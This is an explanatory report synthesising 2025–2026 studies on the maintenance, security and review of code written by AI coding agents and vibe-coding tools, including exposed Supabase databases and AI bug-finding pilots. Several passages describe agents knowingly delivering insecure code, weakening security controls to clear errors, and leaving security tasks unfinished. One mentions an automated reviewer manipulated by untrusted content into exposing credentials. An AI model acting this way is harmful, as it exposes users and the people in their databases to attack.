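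Agents have chosen dependency versions less safely than people. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared dependency changes by agents and people in popular repositories. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A safe version was already available in 87% of those cases for agents. The agents and people may have been doing different work, and the agents dated from 2025, but the result is evidence against the idea that agents simply choose better. An old version of a popular package can be more dangerous than an obscure package with no known flaws.

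The projects that Twist and Zhang studied merged 198 of the 345 pull requests that added dependencies. The projects' maintainers would then have to keep both the agents' code and the added packages working.

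## What happens to agent-written code after it is accepted

Several research groups have measured how much work that is by following agent-written code after projects merged it. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line that agents and people added to 182 GitHub projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They followed each line until a later commit changed or deleted it, or the period ended. They recognised agents' commits by the names and signatures agents leave, so code that a developer copied from a chatbot counts as human. This probably makes agent and human code look more alike than they are.

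### Agents' lines and people's lines

Xia and Miller used hazard ratios to compare how long agent-written and human-written lines last, because a simple count of changed lines would be misleading. A line merged in May 2025 had a year in which someone could change it, while a line merged in April 2026 had a few weeks. The hazard is the chance that a line nobody has touched so far gets changed now. If developers change 2 in every 100 untouched human-written lines in a given week, and 3 in every 100 untouched agent-written lines of the same age, the hazard ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that agent-written lines last longer. Xia and Miller compared lines only within the same project, since some projects rewrite their code constantly and others hardly at all.

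For all later changes together, the hazard ratio was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.45. Because the interval includes 1, the difference between agent-written and human-written code was not significant. By the end of the period, 75.8% of agent-written lines were still untouched, compared with 65.6% of human-written ones, but the agents' lines were also newer on average. Results varied widely between projects, and agents' code needed far more changes than people's in some and far fewer in others.

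Xia and Miller sorted the later commits by purpose. Corrective commits, meaning bug fixes, security fixes and reversals, changed agent-written lines at 1.49 times the rate for human-written lines (interval 1.05 to 2.12). The absolute gap is modest. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones.

They also ran an automated scanner on the code before and after each commit. Per line, agents' commits introduced 1.51 times as many high-severity security warnings as people's (interval 1.33 to 1.70). A warning means only that the code matches a suspicious pattern, and some are false alarms. But unlike the number of bug fixes, the scanner's count doesn't depend on whether anyone at the project is looking for problems. Per line, agents' changes to dependency lists also brought in 1.15 times as many packages with serious known vulnerabilities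 as people's changes did. Singla and colleagues found a similar gap in the package versions that agents chose.

Human developers do some of the extra repair work. When agents' share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher in one month, the odds that a commit the next month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was about the same when only commits by human developers were counted.

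### Merging without review

Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for each of 177 projects, comparing how quickly agents' lines and people's lines change, and tested whether six characteristics of the projects could predict it. Only the no-review rate, the share of a project's merged pull requests that received no code review, had a significant effect. The predicted hazard ratio is 1.75 times as high for a project that reviews nothing as for an otherwise similar one that reviews everything. A difference of ten percentage points multiplies the ratio by about 1.06 (1.75 to the power of 0.1). For example, if agents' and people's lines change at the same rate in a project that leaves 30% of its pull requests unreviewed, the model predicts that agents' lines will change about 6% faster than people's in an otherwise similar project that leaves 40% unreviewed.

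This result is fragile. The interval for the multiplier runs from 1.01 to 3.04, so the increase for each ten points could be from 0.1% to about 12%. The six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The outcome also includes every kind of later change, not only repairs, so a project that skips review and soon builds new features on its agents' code would get the same score as one that skips review and soon has to fix that code.

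The result also does not show that skipping review causes the extra changes. Developers of an early prototype may skip review because they expect to rewrite everything. Xia and Miller call the finding an association, but their discussion says that projects which merge agents' code without review have the largest burden. The model cannot show that, because the no-review rate covers people's pull requests as well as agents'. They also suggest that weak testing is associated with a larger burden, but they estimate a higher ratio for projects that changed more test files, and that estimate is not statistically significant.

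Unreviewed merging may still matter, and it was common in 2025. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 agent pull requests in popular projects. About 20,600 had no recorded review and another 7,600 had been reviewed only by agents, together 84% of the total. Maintainers may have read some of the changes with no recorded review, since they can accept a change without leaving a comment.

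Among repositories with agent pull requests, the share that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Projects that still skipped some reviews left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes.

That is a sensible way to save time if the tests are good. But *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make slow code faster, found that in 17 of 28 merged fixes, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests may catch other mistakes, but they could not have shown that the fix worked.

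### Why other studies disagree

Other evidence is mixed on Xia and Miller's finding that agents' code needs more repairs. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) used an AI model to identify pull requests that repaired the specific change made by an earlier one, and checked the model's judgments against their own. They found that 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a repair within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39).

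In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed 508 AI-written files and 508 human-written files from the same 100 repositories for at least six months each. The AI-written files received fewer later commits (1,543 against 1,695) and fewer bug fixes (181 against 284).

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) also found that agents' code lasted well. Across about 649,000 lines in 215 repositories, agent-written lines changed more slowly than human-written ones, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (interval 0.75 to 0.93). The difference came mainly from GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. Code by Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous engineer, changed about as fast as people's code.

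*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares five agents over the 90 days after merging, and its main finding is that the agents differ. Projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The other three agents' rates did not differ significantly from people's. Kraishan detected reversals from commit messages in the history of one file per pull request, so the rates may include some reversals of other changes to the same file.

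| Study | What the researchers counted | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Any later change to a line | No significant difference |
| Xia and Miller | Corrective changes to a line | 1.49 times the rate |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Repairs of the merged change within 30 days | 1.62 times the odds |
| Sawada and colleagues | Bug-fix commits to a file | 181 against 284 |
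| Rahman and colleagues, *Will It Survive?* | Any later change to a line | 0.83 times the rate |
| Kraishan | Reversals within 90 days | Codex lower, Devin higher, others similar |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the code is counted. *Will It Survive?* gives each pull request the same weight, however many lines it adds. Rahman and colleagues explain this choice with a hypothetical repository of 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the other 99 add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests. In their real data, one pull request contained more than 40% of Devin's lines. When they weighted every line equally, the overall hazard ratio moved to 0.91 and was no longer statistically significant.

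In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same team (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then tested how far such choices could explain the conflict by applying the designs of five published studies, as closely as they could, to a single set of code. With Xia and Miller's design, they also found no significant overall difference (hazard ratio 0.92). For corrective work, the hazard ratio depended on how the commits were sorted. It was 0.68 when they relied first on keywords in the commit messages and 1.37 when AI models did the sorting, but neither figure was significant.

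One commit, whose message begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", changed 128 lines that Devin had written, mostly their formatting. A keyword rule counts it as a bug fix because of the word "fix", while two of the three AI models counted it as a general improvement. Xia and Miller also used keywords first, with an AI model for unclear cases, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with one author's reading of 100 commits. But two people who labelled commits for *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* agreed with each other much less, so the purpose of a commit seems to be partly a matter of opinion.

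Sawada and colleagues counted commits to whole files, so a fix to a line written by a person counts toward the agent's total if an agent created the file. When Rahman and colleagues counted by file in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the result depended on the agent. Devin's files received 0.156 later commits a month, compared with 0.140 for people's files and 0.102 for the other agents' files. Sawada and colleagues also left out Codex because its commits are hard to identify.

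The samples differ too, since all these researchers except Xia and Miller studied pull requests from the summer of 2025 or earlier, when the agents were much weaker. This may partly explain why Kraishan's security results differ from Xia and Miller's. In Kraishan's data, 2.9% of agents' pull requests contained a suspicious pattern, compared with 4.6% of people's. Kraishan also searched for only eight types of weakness and counted pull requests that contained any of them, while Xia and Miller used a broader scanner and counted warnings per line.

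The evidence that agents' code needs more repairs than people's code is moderate. The strongest support comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, because they checked whether each later pull request actually repaired the earlier one. However, they confirmed repairs to only 74 agent pull requests and 95 human ones in the period they compared, and most merged code from either source needed no repair.

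### Checks in small projects

All these researchers chose projects that somebody was maintaining. Xia and Miller started with 2,860 projects and removed 2,631 for having too little sustained activity. The 182 left after further filtering averaged 4,867 stars and 70 human contributors. Kraishan used repositories with more than 100 stars, as did Sawada and colleagues, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues required at least 500. For *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues dropped any project with fewer than two contributors, a rule that would have excluded plain-dates.

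*Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examines software closer to the low-use kind. The researchers found 335 GitHub repositories whose owners describe them as vibe-coded, with a median of 9 stars. They checked each one for tests, which are small programs that run the main code and check the result, and for files that tell a service such as GitHub Actions to run commands whenever the code changes.

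For comparison, they chose a control group of 335 repositories with similar languages, ages, commit counts and star counts. They also chose several groups of popular repositories. The last column below shows their counts, recalculated as shares of all 335 repositories in each group.

| Group | Contain tests | Have automated commands | Have automated commands that mention tests |
|---|---|---|---|
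| Vibe-coded | 52.8% | 43.6% | 30.1% |
| Control group | 57.0% | 52.5% | 40.6% |
| Recently popular | 88.4% | 87.2% | 75.8% |
| Most starred on GitHub | 94.6% | 91.9% | 84.8% |

Vibe-coded repositories contain tests about as often as other small ones, and the gap of four percentage points could easily be chance. Both groups have tests far less often than popular projects, so missing tests seem to be linked more to a project being small and little known than to its being vibe-coded. The gap in the last column is larger, at ten points, so owners of vibe-coded projects may be less likely to have their tests run automatically. Tests that have to be run by hand give little protection to a project whose owner has stopped paying attention.

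The control group probably also contains AI-written code. Hora and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 75% of new GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by early 2026. So they are probably comparing, in part, owners who call their work vibe-coded with owners who use the same tools without saying so. The comparison cannot show how often people who write all their own code include tests.

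The share of vibe-coded repositories with tests rose from 18.2% of those created in February and March 2025 to 72.2% of those created in October and November 2026. Current agents often write and run tests without being asked, which may explain most of the rise. Nearly half of the vibe-coded repositories with tests had them from the first commit. Hora and colleagues did not assess the quality of the tests, and an owner who hasn't read the code is unlikely to have read the tests.

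The sample also leaves out the least-used software. Hora and colleagues included only projects with at least five stars, to filter out abandoned and trivial ones, so plain-dates, which has three, would not have qualified.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,240 mostly small repositories where developers had published logs of their chats with AI coding tools. In 608 of these, the first recorded chat came after the repository was on GitHub, which allowed a comparison of activity before and after that chat. The typical repository had one active contributor in both periods. Median monthly commits fell from 4.8 before the first chat to 1.0 afterwards, and the median repository had no commits that changed a test file in either period. Measures of quality, such as failed automated checks, did not clearly worsen.

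The fall in commits does not show that AI use leads people to abandon projects, because new projects are often busiest at the start. The decline in this group was also not statistically significant once Fang and colleagues allowed for earlier trends. The decline was clearer in 114 older and larger projects, where a short burst of activity followed the first chat. In either case, much less activity remains during which someone might notice a mistake.

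Reviews are hard to measure in such repositories because people rarely use pull requests. Fang and colleagues collected 657,971 commits and only 9,510 pull requests, about one for every 69 commits. A pull request can contain many commits, but owners must have added a great deal of code directly, and the no-review rate excludes it. If a sole owner commits all their own code directly and merges one outside pull request after reading it, the project's no-review rate is zero, even though nobody else has read the owner's code.

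### Unchanged code

Researchers who track lines of code until someone changes them cannot distinguish code that works from broken code that nobody fixes. In such a study, plain-dates would have a very high survival rate, because nobody changed any of its forty lines after Ana left, including the one that sends a malformed date into an endless loop.

The number of bug fixes has the same weakness. Suppose two programs each contain 100 flaws, and maintainers fix every flaw that users report. In a year, the thousands of people using one program report 60 flaws, while the ten people using the other report three. The little-used program looks twenty times as good because it needed one-twentieth as many fixes, but it has 97 flaws left and the popular one has 40.

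Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that developers may leave AI-written files alone because they find them hard to understand, or because the program rarely uses them. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues tried to rule out hidden flaws in agents' code by checking whether bug fixes made up an unusually large share of the later changes to it. The share was only slightly higher than for people's code (35.6% against 32.5%). This is mildly reassuring for busy projects, but it would mean little for a repository with no active users, where flaws go unnoticed.

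A better test would look for flaws without waiting for users to report them. The scanner results from Xia and Miller come closest among these studies, and they are less favourable to agents than the overall rate of change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier work in which 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems detected by automated tools were still present in the latest version of the code. Nobody has published the same figure for repositories with a handful of stars. If their owners never run a scanner and rarely change the code, the share that remains is probably much higher.

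Many of those flaws may do little harm while hardly anyone runs the program, but they would start to matter if it gained users.

### Agents as maintainers

If the owner of an agent-written program no longer maintains it, an agent might maintain it instead. Agents already change a good deal of their own code, but estimates of how much differ widely.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Share by agents |
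|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Changes to agent-written lines | Nearly half |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed repairs of agents' pull requests | 72.6% |
| Sawada and colleagues | Later commits to AI-written files | 16.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* | Commits that changed agent-written lines | 12.3% |

The high figure from Takerngsaksiri et al. covers only quick repairs, nearly all of them made by the agent that had written the code. Sawada et al. and Rahman et al. counted every kind of later work, and people did most of it. These results are compatible because an agent may finish its own recent work while people do nearly everything that comes later.

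Xia and Miller's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. They counted lines, but so did Rahman and colleagues, who found that the agents' share was below 10%. A more likely explanation for the difference is that Xia and Miller selected projects that used agents steadily for months and followed them into 2026, when agents were doing much more of the work on GitHub. If so, the lower figures are already out of date for such projects.

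Some of what looks like maintenance is unfinished work. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman and colleagues found that Devin typically changed its own code within three days of the merge. Of the 20 such changes they read, 14 continued the original job or a series of similar jobs. Copilot typically changed its code after about six weeks, and 14 of the 20 changes they read were genuine maintenance, such as a new feature or an unrelated fix. The samples are small, and 12 of the 20 Copilot changes came from one Microsoft project, but they show that an agent can maintain code it wrote weeks earlier.

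In most of these cases, a person was still involved. For example, a developer assigns a problem to Copilot's agent and then reviews the result. The Perl maintainer who merged 575 pull requests in three weeks worked similarly. These figures therefore mostly describe maintainers who use agents as tools. An orphaned package has nobody to assign the work or to publish the result from the right account.

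An owner could instead set up an agent to watch for bug reports, write fixes and publish them without further instructions. Someone would then need another way to find out whether the fixes worked. *Merged, Not Measured* suggests checking this is difficult even with people involved. Of 30 agent-written performance fixes that maintainers had accepted, nine brought no significant improvement or slowed the program. Nearly half changed the program's behavior in situations the accompanying tests did not cover.

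Such an agent would also have to read messages from strangers, some of whom may try to manipulate it. Xia and Miller mention an automated reviewer based on Claude Code that exposed a project's secret credentials after it processed untrusted content. An agent with publishing rights would be a more valuable target, because an attacker who misled it could send harmful code to every user without winning over an owner like Tarr or Collin.

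Xia and Miller object to automated review for a different reason. Review is the last point at which a person decides what enters a project. If agents take over reviewing, the project may come to depend on more code than anyone could check, and that dependence would be very hard to reverse. They say their data do not show that automated review is worse than human review.

This objection is strongest for projects that already have human reviewers. A vibe-coded application with one owner usually has none, so an agent that reads its code and reports problems would add a check without replacing a human reviewer. Giving the agent permission to publish changes is riskier, particularly for small finished packages. Plain-dates only ever needed one repair, and an agent that kept tidying its forty lines would have had many chances to break the clinic's site.

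## Do few users protect a program? Browser extensions and vibe-coded web applications

Most flaws in little-used software may never hurt anyone because so few people run it. Someone who breaks into a recipe planner with six users gets only their shopping lists. The planner's owner probably knows all six people and can tell them if it stops working.

Software that people generate for their own use also avoids the kind of takeover that hit event-stream, XZ Utils and arrayref. The recipe planner has no outside maintainer for an attacker to befriend or impersonate. Any packages it uses still have outside maintainers, so the protection covers only the code that the owner generated.

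### Replacing a package with generated code

A programmer can extend that protection by generating code instead of installing a package. Ben, for example, could remove plain-dates from calendar-kit and ask an agent for forty lines of code that do the same job. An attacker who took over plain-dates could then no longer use it to reach calendar-kit's users, and Ben could repair the date code himself without waiting for Ana to reply.

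However, he would no longer hear about flaws that other people find. Tools such as Dependabot match advisories to a program's dependencies, and Ben's forty lines would not be a dependency. If the agent had made the same mistake as Ana, Ben and the clinic would get no warning from an advisory about plain-dates, and a corrected version would not help them.

Generated code also multiplies the work of finding and fixing flaws. A researcher who reads plain-dates checks it for everyone who uses it. Suppose 1,000 projects replace it with code of their own, and agents make the malformed-date mistake in 100 of them. The other 900 are better off than before, but people now have to find and fix the mistake 100 times, when one new release of plain-dates would have been enough.

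Ben would lose very little by replacing plain-dates, since it is orphaned and nobody audited it. Replacing a widely examined package for encryption or logins would be a much worse choice, because such code is hard to get right and a mistake in it may cause no visible problem.

It is unclear how often agents write their own substitutes for existing packages. The agents that Twist and Zhang studied rarely added a dependency. They may have written substitutes instead, but most changes to an established project need no new package, whoever makes them.

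### Why criminals ignored small programs

The idea that nobody would bother to attack a small program is really a claim about costs. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express it as a formula for criminals who want money:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building an attack

Much of the work of attacking a program is the same whether it has a thousand users or a million, because an attacker has to understand the program before finding a flaw in it. Popular programs are usually harder to break because more people have tested them, but the difference in difficulty is much smaller than the difference in users. The paper compares a program with 10,000 users to one with 10 million. Attacking the smaller one probably takes much less work, but not 1,000 times less, so a criminal does better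 by attacking the larger one.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that if the fixed cost is even $1,000, an attacker needs at least several thousand potential victims to expect a profit. That implies a profit of well under a dollar per user. A program with fewer users could be full of easy flaws and still not be worth attacking.

Honest researchers also had little financial reason to examine programs with few users. Large projects may pay tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars for a report of a serious flaw, while small ones often have no security contact at all. Low use therefore protected programs from criminals but left their flaws in place, and AI models then made those flaws cheaper to find. If models make it profitable to attack programs that were never worth a person's time, they will probably find many flaws that nobody has noticed.

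A model does not have to be very reliable for this to work. If 10% of attempted attacks fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker earns about 10% less. But a maintainer who receives reports of the same imagined flaws has to read all of them.

Models may also raise the profit per victim, so that an attacker needs fewer victims. Ordinary ransomware locks everyone's files and demands payment, because tailoring the demand to each victim would take too much human work. Carlini and colleagues had models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron. The models found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, although the search cost between $60 and $100 instead of $1.50.

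The formula leaves out attackers who want something other than money. Carlini and colleagues also exclude attackers who target particular victims, as the event-stream attacker did.

### Two hundred browser extensions

Carlini and colleagues used Chrome extensions to test whether a model could find flaws in programs this small. They chose 200 at random from the Chrome Web Store, each with fewer than 1,000 users and less than 500 kilobytes of code. They gave each extension's code to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and asked it to report any flaw an attacker could use.

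The model flagged 54 extensions. The researchers checked every report by hand and confirmed 19, rating three of the flaws high severity and 16 medium. At least 9.5% of the extensions studied therefore had a usable flaw. The true share may be higher, because the researchers checked only flagged extensions by hand.

They reported the flaws to the contact address for each extension. One developer replied and patched the extension, and none of the others answered.

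The model cost $270 to run, or $1.35 per extension and $90 per high-severity flaw. Carlini and colleagues judged that such attacks were very unlikely to be profitable yet. They noted that companies with millions of users pay an average of $501 for a similar type of flaw, so one that affects a few hundred people should be worth far less.

That conclusion depends heavily on the profit per user, which the test did not measure. By the paper's estimate, an attacker would need several thousand victims to recover $1,000, so an extension with just under 1,000 users might bring in $200 or $300, well above $90. But the $90 does not include the hours people spent checking reports, and the model could not yet build working attacks to prove that the flaws were real, so an attacker in 2025 would have had to pay for both kinds of work.

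The checking has since become much easier to automate. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) used AI agents to search 200 web applications for flaws and another agent to test whether each suspected flaw was real. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 1,287 findings that remained and confirmed 1,186, or 92%. In the extension test, people confirmed only 35% of what the model had flagged. The software and the methods were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the fixed effort an attack requires has fallen a good deal since 2025.

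Much less evidence exists about what criminals have done with this. There seems to be no published count of attacks on little-used software since 2025, so nobody can say how much more common they have become. The 2026 attacks on the Arch User Repository show that small targets are attractive when each one takes almost no effort to compromise, though those attackers exploited the repository's adoption rules and did not have to search for flaws. Owners of small programs have good reason to expect obscurity to protect them less than it did in 2025, but how much less is unknown.

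### Two hundred vibe-coded applications

People presumably wrote most of the extensions in the 2025 test, but Deng and colleagues looked for software that agents had written almost entirely. They began with 74,800 GitHub repositories with traces of Claude Code or of Lovable, a service that builds web applications from plain-language instructions. They removed very small and very large repositories, those with little documentation, and tutorials. They then kept only projects in which an agent had made the first commit and written at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code.

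This left 9,041 applications, of which 8,695 were web applications. The typical one had about 8,300 lines of code and took about eight days to build. Of the web applications, 984 (11%) were online at a public address, and the researchers picked 200 of those at random to audit.

The study did not select applications by number of users, so it has no threshold for low use. An application can have a public address and no visitors. Some of the 200 may have had no users besides their owners, and others may have been real businesses.

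The audit found at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). The median among those was six. Deng and colleagues rated about two-thirds of the flaws as high or critical severity. They sorted the flaws into ten classes defined by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes a standard list of weaknesses in web applications. These were the five largest:

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Flaws found | Share of applications |
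|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | People can see or change things they have no right to | 339 | 64.0% |
| Injection | The application treats text from a visitor as commands or code | 199 | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | The application does not properly check who someone is | 176 | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | Passwords, keys or other secrets lack proper protection | 112 | 36.5% |
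| Security misconfiguration | The application runs with unsafe settings | 108 | 36.5% |

Another 28% of the applications had problems in their software supply chain, such as outdated packages with known flaws. Generated applications still depend on outside packages, and an owner who has never looked at those packages is unlikely to update them.

The study shows that deployed vibe-coded applications are usually insecure, but it leaves open whether people would have done better, because it has no comparison group of human-written applications. Deng and colleagues list rates from OWASP next to their own but warn against comparing them directly, because OWASP's data covers different software and comes from different methods. OWASP reports broken access control in 3.74% of applications, compared with 64% in the study. Auditing each application four times with AI, as the study did, would probably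 find many flaws in human amateurs' websites too. Hora and colleagues found that small projects often lacked tests whether or not their owners called them vibe-coded, and the same could be true of security flaws.

It is more informative about how the flaws arose. In 55.5% of cases, the code broke a security rule that the owner had never mentioned, such as the rule to scramble passwords before storing them. An experienced programmer may follow such a rule without being told, but an owner who has never heard of it cannot ask for it, and the application looks the same without it. In another 4.2% of cases, an agent left a security task for later and nobody finished it. For example, one application went online without a password check, although its login page contained a note to add one.

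### Newer models and better instructions

Many of these applications came from older models, so Deng and colleagues tested whether newer models would repeat the mistakes. For 70 of the flaws, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an agent running one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to add the same feature again. They ran each of eight setups three times per flaw. The table gives the results for seven of the setups.

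| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Mid-range model, short request | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Added security guidance for the agent | 11.9% |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Request asks the agent to review its own changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

The mid-range model avoided the original flaw about three-quarters of the time. That figure overstates its safety, because the researchers checked only for the original flaw or a similar one, and the agent may have introduced others. The strongest model did no better, so owners probably cannot rely on the next model release to solve the problem.

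Asking for production-ready code cut the rate by more than half, and an owner needs no training to add that phrase. The detailed technical request did worst. Deng and colleagues suggest that it led the agent to follow the instructions literally and use less of its own judgment about security. This is a problem for owners who copy technical instructions they do not understand.

In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment in the code. Someone who chose vibe coding to avoid reading code probably would not read that comment, though a professional might.

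### People in the database

The number of users is a fair guide to how many people an attack on a browser extension could harm, since the extension runs on their computers. But an attack on an application that stores records about other people can also harm people who never use it. Suppose a clinic receptionist builds a tool for tracking appointments and shares it with two colleagues. The tool has three users, but its database may hold the names and medical complaints of 5,000 patients.

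Companies have put such tools online without meaning to. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive corporate data. Some of these platforms made applications public by default, so an employee could publish an internal tool without realising it.

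In one well-documented case, Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents to post, comment and vote on, exposed its users' data. *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that its founder said AI had written all of its code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change everything in its database, including 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. A stranger could have posted as any agent on the network.

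Moltbook's popularity probably helped Wiz find the problem, since researchers have more reason to examine a widely discussed product. Popularity probably also helped researchers find the problem in an application for setting exams and managing grades, which had more than 100,000 views on a page where Lovable featured it. According to Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*, the application exposed the data of more than 18,000 people. An application with three users and 5,000 patient records would not attract that attention.

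### The same mistake in thousands of applications

Moltbook and the grading application both kept their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases for web applications. In such applications, the visitor's browser often contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can see. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), a German news report, explains that this is safe only if the owner has set rules for which records each visitor may see. If those rules are missing or too loose, the database will respond to requests from anyone.

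The mistake is common. In September 2026 the security company UpGuard reported that it could read 16,326 Supabase databases without logging in (Loupia, 2026, *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*). *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page by Abbi Labs, which sells such monitoring, adds that UpGuard had examined about 300,000 websites and that 9,104 of the databases held personal data. That would mean about 5% of the websites had an open database. UpGuard blames applications designed by coding agents, but people also forget access rules, and these figures do not compare agents with people.

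KIberblick describes a second analysis, in which the Hamburg security company Crissy Field, working with the newspaper Handelsblatt, examined 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase. Of these, 24,664 sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. This is often harmless, since a shop, for example, has to show its products to everyone. In 7,403 cases the records included email addresses, though some of those were public contact addresses or test data. Other data was clearly private, including more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and a forum's 200,000 chat messages.

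Crissy Field sells security reviews, and its sample came from a public web archive that does not represent all Lovable applications. Handelsblatt reported that thieves could have been using the gap for at least a year. Neither analysis shows how many thieves used it.

These results weaken the argument that low use protects an application. In the formula from Carlini and colleagues, an attacker pays the fixed cost separately for each program, so a program with few users is a poor target. When thousands of applications share a mistake, the attacker pays most of that cost once and gains victims from all of them. UpGuard could check 300,000 websites because it was looking for the same problem on each. The owner of an application with ten users may be right that nobody would study it individually, but an attacker can find a shared mistake without doing so.

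### What Lovable and Supabase changed

The problem was publicly known well before these analyses. A vulnerability record from May 2025 describes access rules in Lovable-built sites that were too weak to stop strangers from reading or changing data. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) notes that Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. That argument is hard to reconcile with a product for people who cannot program, since many of them would not know that access rules exist.

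Lovable has nevertheless added checks. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) mentions a security scan that uses AI models to find problems and can fix them automatically. According to KIberblick, by November 2026 a quick version checked for missing access rules and other problems whenever an owner published an application. The more thorough version runs only if the owner starts it, and Lovable warns that neither version guarantees security. A scan at publication also misses any application that went online before the scan was introduced and whose owner never republishes it.

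Since 30 October 2026, Supabase has by default left new tables out of the web interface that browsers use to reach a database, unless someone adds them, according to Abbi Labs. This should help owners who know nothing about access rules, because a forgotten step now leaves the data closed instead of open. The change could matter a great deal, since AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases, according to *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026).

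An agent could still undo the new default. Deng and colleagues traced 8.4% of the flaws in their audit to agents that removed a visible error by weakening a security control. A closed table would cause such an error the first time the application tried to read it, and an agent might respond by opening the table to everyone. There is no evidence yet on how often this happens.

The change also applies only to new tables, so the databases that UpGuard could read stay open until their owners change the rules. Some of those owners have probably forgotten that their applications are still online.

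## AI bug-finding and the shortage of people to fix what it finds

Somebody else's AI model could audit applications that their owners have forgotten. In the 2025 test of browser extensions, running the model cost $1.35 per extension. By May 2026, npm was gaining roughly 90,000 low-use packages a month, and searching a month's worth at that price would cost about $120,000. The $12.5 million that GitHub and four other companies have committed to open-source security would pay for more than eight years of these monthly searches.

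A model can search an obscure package as easily as a famous one, and human auditors have never come close to that coverage. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. On this view, models can thoroughly audit software that no person has ever read.

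But the $120,000 pays only for the search. Someone still has to confirm each flaw, repair it and publish the repair.

### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, designed a pilot around those later steps. The companies began with thousands of unverified AI findings and privately sent 99 vetted ones to the maintainers of six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

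According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model called MAI Cyber scanned the code, and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then tested the remaining findings by hand, confirmed that the flaws were real and worked out specific fixes before the maintainers received a report. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings were reported to maintainers.

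The researchers spent about two days on each of the six projects. If one person did this work, the checking took 12 working days, or about an hour per report. If all seven researchers worked on every project for two days, it took 84 working days, or most of a day per report. A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the projects, used to need 30 to 60 minutes to read and understand a report before starting on a fix, so the researchers did some of the work that maintainers would otherwise have done.

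By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached an official release. The other 41 fixes were in the projects' code but not in any version that users would normally install. More releases have probably followed, since the count stopped two days before GitHub published the results.

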